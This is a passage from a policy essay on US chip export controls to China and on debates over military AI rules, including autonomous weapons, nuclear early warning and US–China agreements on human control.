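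Both essays are probably right. China wanted its own chips long before 2022, and a ban on foreign chips gives domestic chipmakers customers they would otherwise have had to compete for. The main policy question is whether the controls slow Chinese AI over the next few years more than they strengthen Chinese chipmaking later, and neither essay gives numbers for that comparison.

### Direct purchases and civilian models

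The PLA can buy American chips, or it can use a model that a civilian company trained on them. People on both sides of the debate often conflate these two cases, although they require different policies.

Direct purchases are mostly an enforcement problem. The buyers use resellers to conceal their identity, so the useful measures are checks on distributors, inspections and devices that report a chip's location. Universities also need monitoring. C4ADS counted at least 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026, though its examples include a hospital and a container terminal, and some of the military ties it mentions are indirect.

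Export controls on chips cannot be enforced perfectly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024, according to The Wire China. If that is roughly right, a cyber unit that wants four workstations will probably find them. Rented computing is even harder to police because the chips never move to a military site. According to WireScreen, the PLA's logistics force awarded a 20 million renminbi contract for GPU time at a commercial provider.

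The concern about civilian models supports much broader limits. McFaul and Bresnick reason that commercial laboratories build China's best models and the PLA adopts them, so slowing the laboratories would eventually slow the PLA. By this reasoning, it doesn't matter whether Alibaba has any ties to the military. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative policy group American Compass, goes further and treats any export of advanced AI chips to China as support for the Chinese military.

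American hardware has been important to Chinese AI. The research group Epoch AI found that developers trained over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. But export controls would be slow to affect the PLA. They cannot recall a model that is already public, and the laboratory that wanted 16 H100s planned to run versions of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen that were far smaller than the best available. A military satisfied with such models would not notice for some time if progress on the best models slowed. Broad limits also harm American exporters, as well as hospitals, shops and universities that have nothing to do with the PLA.

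### US policy in December 2026

The Trump administration has loosened the controls for one class of chip. Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the president approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a generation behind the company's main Blackwell chips, in return for a 25 percent share of the revenue for the US government. In January the Commerce Department replaced its near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the conditions: sales must not reduce supply to American customers, buyers must have screening procedures, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States.

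In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. The approved customers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated some of the buyers only after the Commerce Department had approved their licences.

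These approvals cover about 9,000 times as many chips as CSET found in 2020 PLA contracts. Their military importance therefore depends almost entirely on the argument about civilian models and on the risk that buyers rent or resell chips to the PLA.

Few of the chips seem to have arrived, however. The records, dated May, are labelled "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that H200 exports had so far been "minimal". Some reached China in August, but by November others were piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was holding back its own approvals, and Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed chips. For much of 2026, then, Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s out of China. That fits Nvidia's claim that China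 can manage without them, although Beijing may instead be accepting slower AI progress in order to build a domestic chip industry.

Congress is moving in the opposite direction from the administration. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet become law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their contents:

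- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips that leave the United States.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines, with 150 days for partner countries to align their own rules.

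The AI Overwatch Act mainly addresses concerns about civilian models, while the MATCH Act mainly addresses the objection that China will make its own chips. The Chip Security Act is most directly relevant to purchases like those of the SSF's former units. Huang made it easier to argue for that act on the day Scott gave his approval. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

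## The Strategic Support Force in arguments over rules for military AI

Export controls limit what China can buy, but rules for military AI would also limit what the United States may do, so the argument about them depends on how Americans expect China to behave. Some conclude that the United States should not bind itself because they see China as an opaque rival adopting AI for cyber, space and information warfare. Others want talks and limits on both sides because they worry that AI in those fields will shorten the time for decisions and affect the systems that warn of nuclear attack.

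The National Security Commission on AI took the first view of autonomous weapons. Arms control specialists, Kania and researchers at CSET are closer to the second. The two camps overlap, because the commission also recommended talks with China. Very little of this writing discusses the SSF by name. The commission wrote about China, and CSET wrote about the PLA as a whole. The SSF's fields of work connect it to the debate.

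### The commission's case against a ban

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, that well-tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorises their use. It thought they might also spare civilians, and cited a study that attributed about half of the civilian casualty incidents caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentified targets.

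The commission opposed a global ban partly because governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. It also argued that nobody could verify compliance unless foreign inspectors could read the code inside a weapon at short notice, which few states would allow. It wrote that Russian and Chinese promises "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mainly restrain countries that keep their word. And if American allies joined without the United States, American and allied forces would find it harder to fight together.

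The evidence about China is the weakest part of this case. China had published nothing like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to approve a lethal system before development and again before fielding. The commission wrote that in Russia and China such procedures "are secret, if they exist at all". It also cited the Blowfish A3, a Chinese drone whose manufacturer advertises autonomous lethal strikes. Secrecy is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that China would break a treaty, and an advertisement is weak evidence of what the PLA permits.

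The commission wanted the United States and its allies to adopt common standards for developing, testing and using these weapons, rather than a ban. It also wanted the United States to declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. It suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and "automated escalation tripwires" that would stop a system from escalating without human approval. According to *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021), arms control experts had urged the commission's representatives in November 2020 to support human control of nuclear decisions, tripwires and talks with China.

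### The objections

Noel Sharkey, a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, attacked the report in the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*. He feared the spread of AI weapons "making decisions about who to kill" and grave violations of international law. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* criticised the commissioners for treating distrust of China and Russia as a reason to race ahead.

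Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* objects that almost everyone agrees machines should not launch nuclear weapons, so the difficult question is what other limits are needed. It adds that autonomous weapons are unpredictable and may speed up decisions beyond human control.

Under the commission's standard, once a human has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could complete the later steps alone. The commission wanted more frequent human approval in cities and less in predictable, thinly populated places such as "underwater or in space". A rule based on how many people are nearby makes sense if the main danger is killing civilians, but it would miss the danger in space, where the SSF operated and where a machine's mistake could blind a satellite that watches for nuclear missiles.

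The commission's positions on verification are also in some tension. It rejected a weapons ban partly because nobody could check compliance, yet it supported a nuclear pledge that it admitted was also impossible to verify. It called the nuclear problem a "classic prisoner's dilemma" and argued that countries would have less incentive to build risky launch systems if they were confident that others weren't building them.

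The commission was describing what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. A pledge can help in such a game even without inspections, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. The assumption that each side prefers mutual restraint is plausible for nuclear launch, since few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war for them. It is less plausible for drones, which could win battles for the side that cheats. So the commission can defend treating nuclear launch and drones differently, but the defence depends on what governments want as well as on what inspectors can see.

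### Chinese doubts and Chinese laboratories

China's promises would mean little if it were indifferent to the risks of military AI. The best public evidence that it is not indifferent is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study of 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022. The study concentrates on 59 articles that discussed technical barriers to military AI. PLA officers, researchers and other affiliates wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16.

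These writers complained that autonomous weapons were unreliable and hard to explain or predict. They feared that an enemy could fool AI with doctored inputs, and that commanders might trust it too much. Some wanted restrictions on military AI because humans might lose control of it. Bresnick also found a warning about using algorithms that are hard to explain in nuclear command or early warning.

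Bresnick selected the 59 articles because they discussed barriers, so the study can't show how common such doubts are in the PLA. He did not claim that the writers influence policy, and he found that they generally still favoured developing the technology. Many of their reservations were also technical. Someone who opposes an autonomous weapon because it is unreliable may stop objecting once it works, although some of the writers also worried about civilian deaths and accidental war.

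Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, described research in PLA laboratories on neural networks that recognise targets in radar images and on algorithms that track moving targets. She named the SSF only in connection with satellite data, writing that it and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, might already use AI to process such data to a limited degree. All of this is compatible with the published doubts, since target recognition can help a human operator as well as an autonomous weapon, and poor recognition was one of the doubters' complaints.

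In their Brookings article on the SSF, Nelson and Epstein warned that AI with "opaque operation" and "uncertain failure modes could be very damaging". They were referring to the PLA in general, which they thought was not focusing on understandable, trustworthy AI. The journal articles Bresnick studied, mostly written before theirs, suggest that Chinese experts were at least discussing the problem, though they don't show that the PLA had tested systems that addressed it.

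More worryingly, China's leaders may trust their own officers less than they trust machines. In its 2026 study of procurement requests, CSET wrote that the PLA sees decision-support AI as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* adds that, if corruption persists, leaders could use AI-enabled command to get around disloyal officers. Such leaders might see a human in the loop as the weak point. NSCAI had acknowledged in an endnote that a political agreement probably wouldn't solve this problem for nuclear weapons. However, Kania thought that probably only Xi could authorise a Chinese nuclear attack, and he could distrust his generals and still trust himself to make that decision.

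### An example: missile early warning

Missile early warning connected the SSF's work to nuclear weapons. Its Base 37 tracked foreign objects in space, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a US Air Force research centre, expected the base to improve the PLA's warning of ballistic missiles. CASI's *The PLA's New Base for SSA* (2023) judged from the base's technical reports and patents that a full missile warning system was a longer-term project. The base now probably belongs to the Aerospace Force, according to CASI's *PLA Aerospace Force Base 37*, and its units run at least some of the large warning radars that used to belong to the PLA Air Force.

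China is also building what the Department of War calls an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let it launch its missiles before an enemy's first strike lands. China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars can then probably confirm the alert. The PLA has likely loaded more than 100 silos with missiles meant to support such a counterstrike. The department doesn't mention the Aerospace Force or AI in its passage on this capability, though elsewhere in the same edition it says that force is responsible for missile early warning.

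A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and China. After the first alert, Chinese leaders would have about 25 minutes to confirm the attack, reach Xi, decide and launch. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave them much less time. AI could save some time by distinguishing real launches from other heat sources and combining satellite and radar tracks.

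Early-warning software that uses AI could also make mistakes. Kania found that Chinese strategists worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, which is understandable for a country with a small arsenal and weak sensors. But software tuned to miss nothing will usually raise more false alarms, and engineers have no real nuclear attacks on China to train it on. In 2019 Kania saw no unambiguous evidence that the PLA had put AI into its nuclear command systems. She also thought better warning could make China calmer in a crisis.

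Neither the Pentagon nor the Aerospace Studies Institute explains what human control would mean in such a system. The last column of this table is therefore analysis, and the division of work is partly inferred:

| Step | Who probably does it | What human control would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and radars detect a launch | Aerospace Force, with some radars possibly still under the Air Force | Officers approve the threshold for an alarm and every change to it |
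| Software combines the data and assesses the attack | Aerospace Force and command centres | Officers can see each sensor's readings separately and reject the software's conclusion |
| Leaders decide whether to retaliate | Central Military Commission, in practice Xi | Leaders know how uncertain the warning is, and silence never counts as approval |
| Crews launch the missiles | Rocket Force | No launch without an order that the crews have checked came from a person |

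A promise that humans will decide on nuclear use covers the third row and perhaps the fourth. China could keep that promise while software in the Aerospace Force determined almost everything Xi knew about an attack. The United States could do the same, because NSCAI supported using AI in early warning and sensor fusion, partly to eliminate false detections.

A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would go further. According to the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), which favours a restrained US foreign policy, it would require human oversight of all processes "informing and executing" a nuclear launch. "Informing" could reasonably include early warning. The bill would bind only the United States, but the society thinks it could help make talks with China possible.

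Cyber operations would remain dangerous even if humans controlled warning systems. Some of the writers Bresnick cites feared cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. The Takshashila Institution argues that concentrating offensive cyber and electronic warfare in the successor forces probably raises the risk of unintended escalation. A country that finds an intruder in its warning network cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to attack, and has little time to find out.

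### What the two governments have agreed

In 2021 NSCAI reported that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that China would reserve nuclear launch decisions for humans. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is close to what the commission had asked for, but it has no means of verification. The Department of War described it as an exception to China's general unwillingness to discuss nuclear risk reduction. China had suspended its arms control consultations with the United States earlier in 2024.

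Donald Trump and Xi reportedly went further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. But in the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which is a much narrower limit. A cyber intrusion or satellite jamming might fall under the first limit but not the second.

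No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, so nobody can check which version the leaders meant. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. For now, it is better treated as a political signal than as a rule.

There is little sign that officers from the SSF or its successors have joined such discussions. The Department of War's list of military contacts in 2024 includes defence policy talks in January, maritime safety meetings in April and November, and a crisis communications meeting in October. It identifies the Chinese defence minister, the head of the Southern Theater Command and officials from the Central Military Commission's international cooperation office, but nobody from the SSF or the three successor forces. Officers from these forces may have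 been in working-level delegations, whose members the department doesn't name. None of the listed meetings had military AI as its stated subject.
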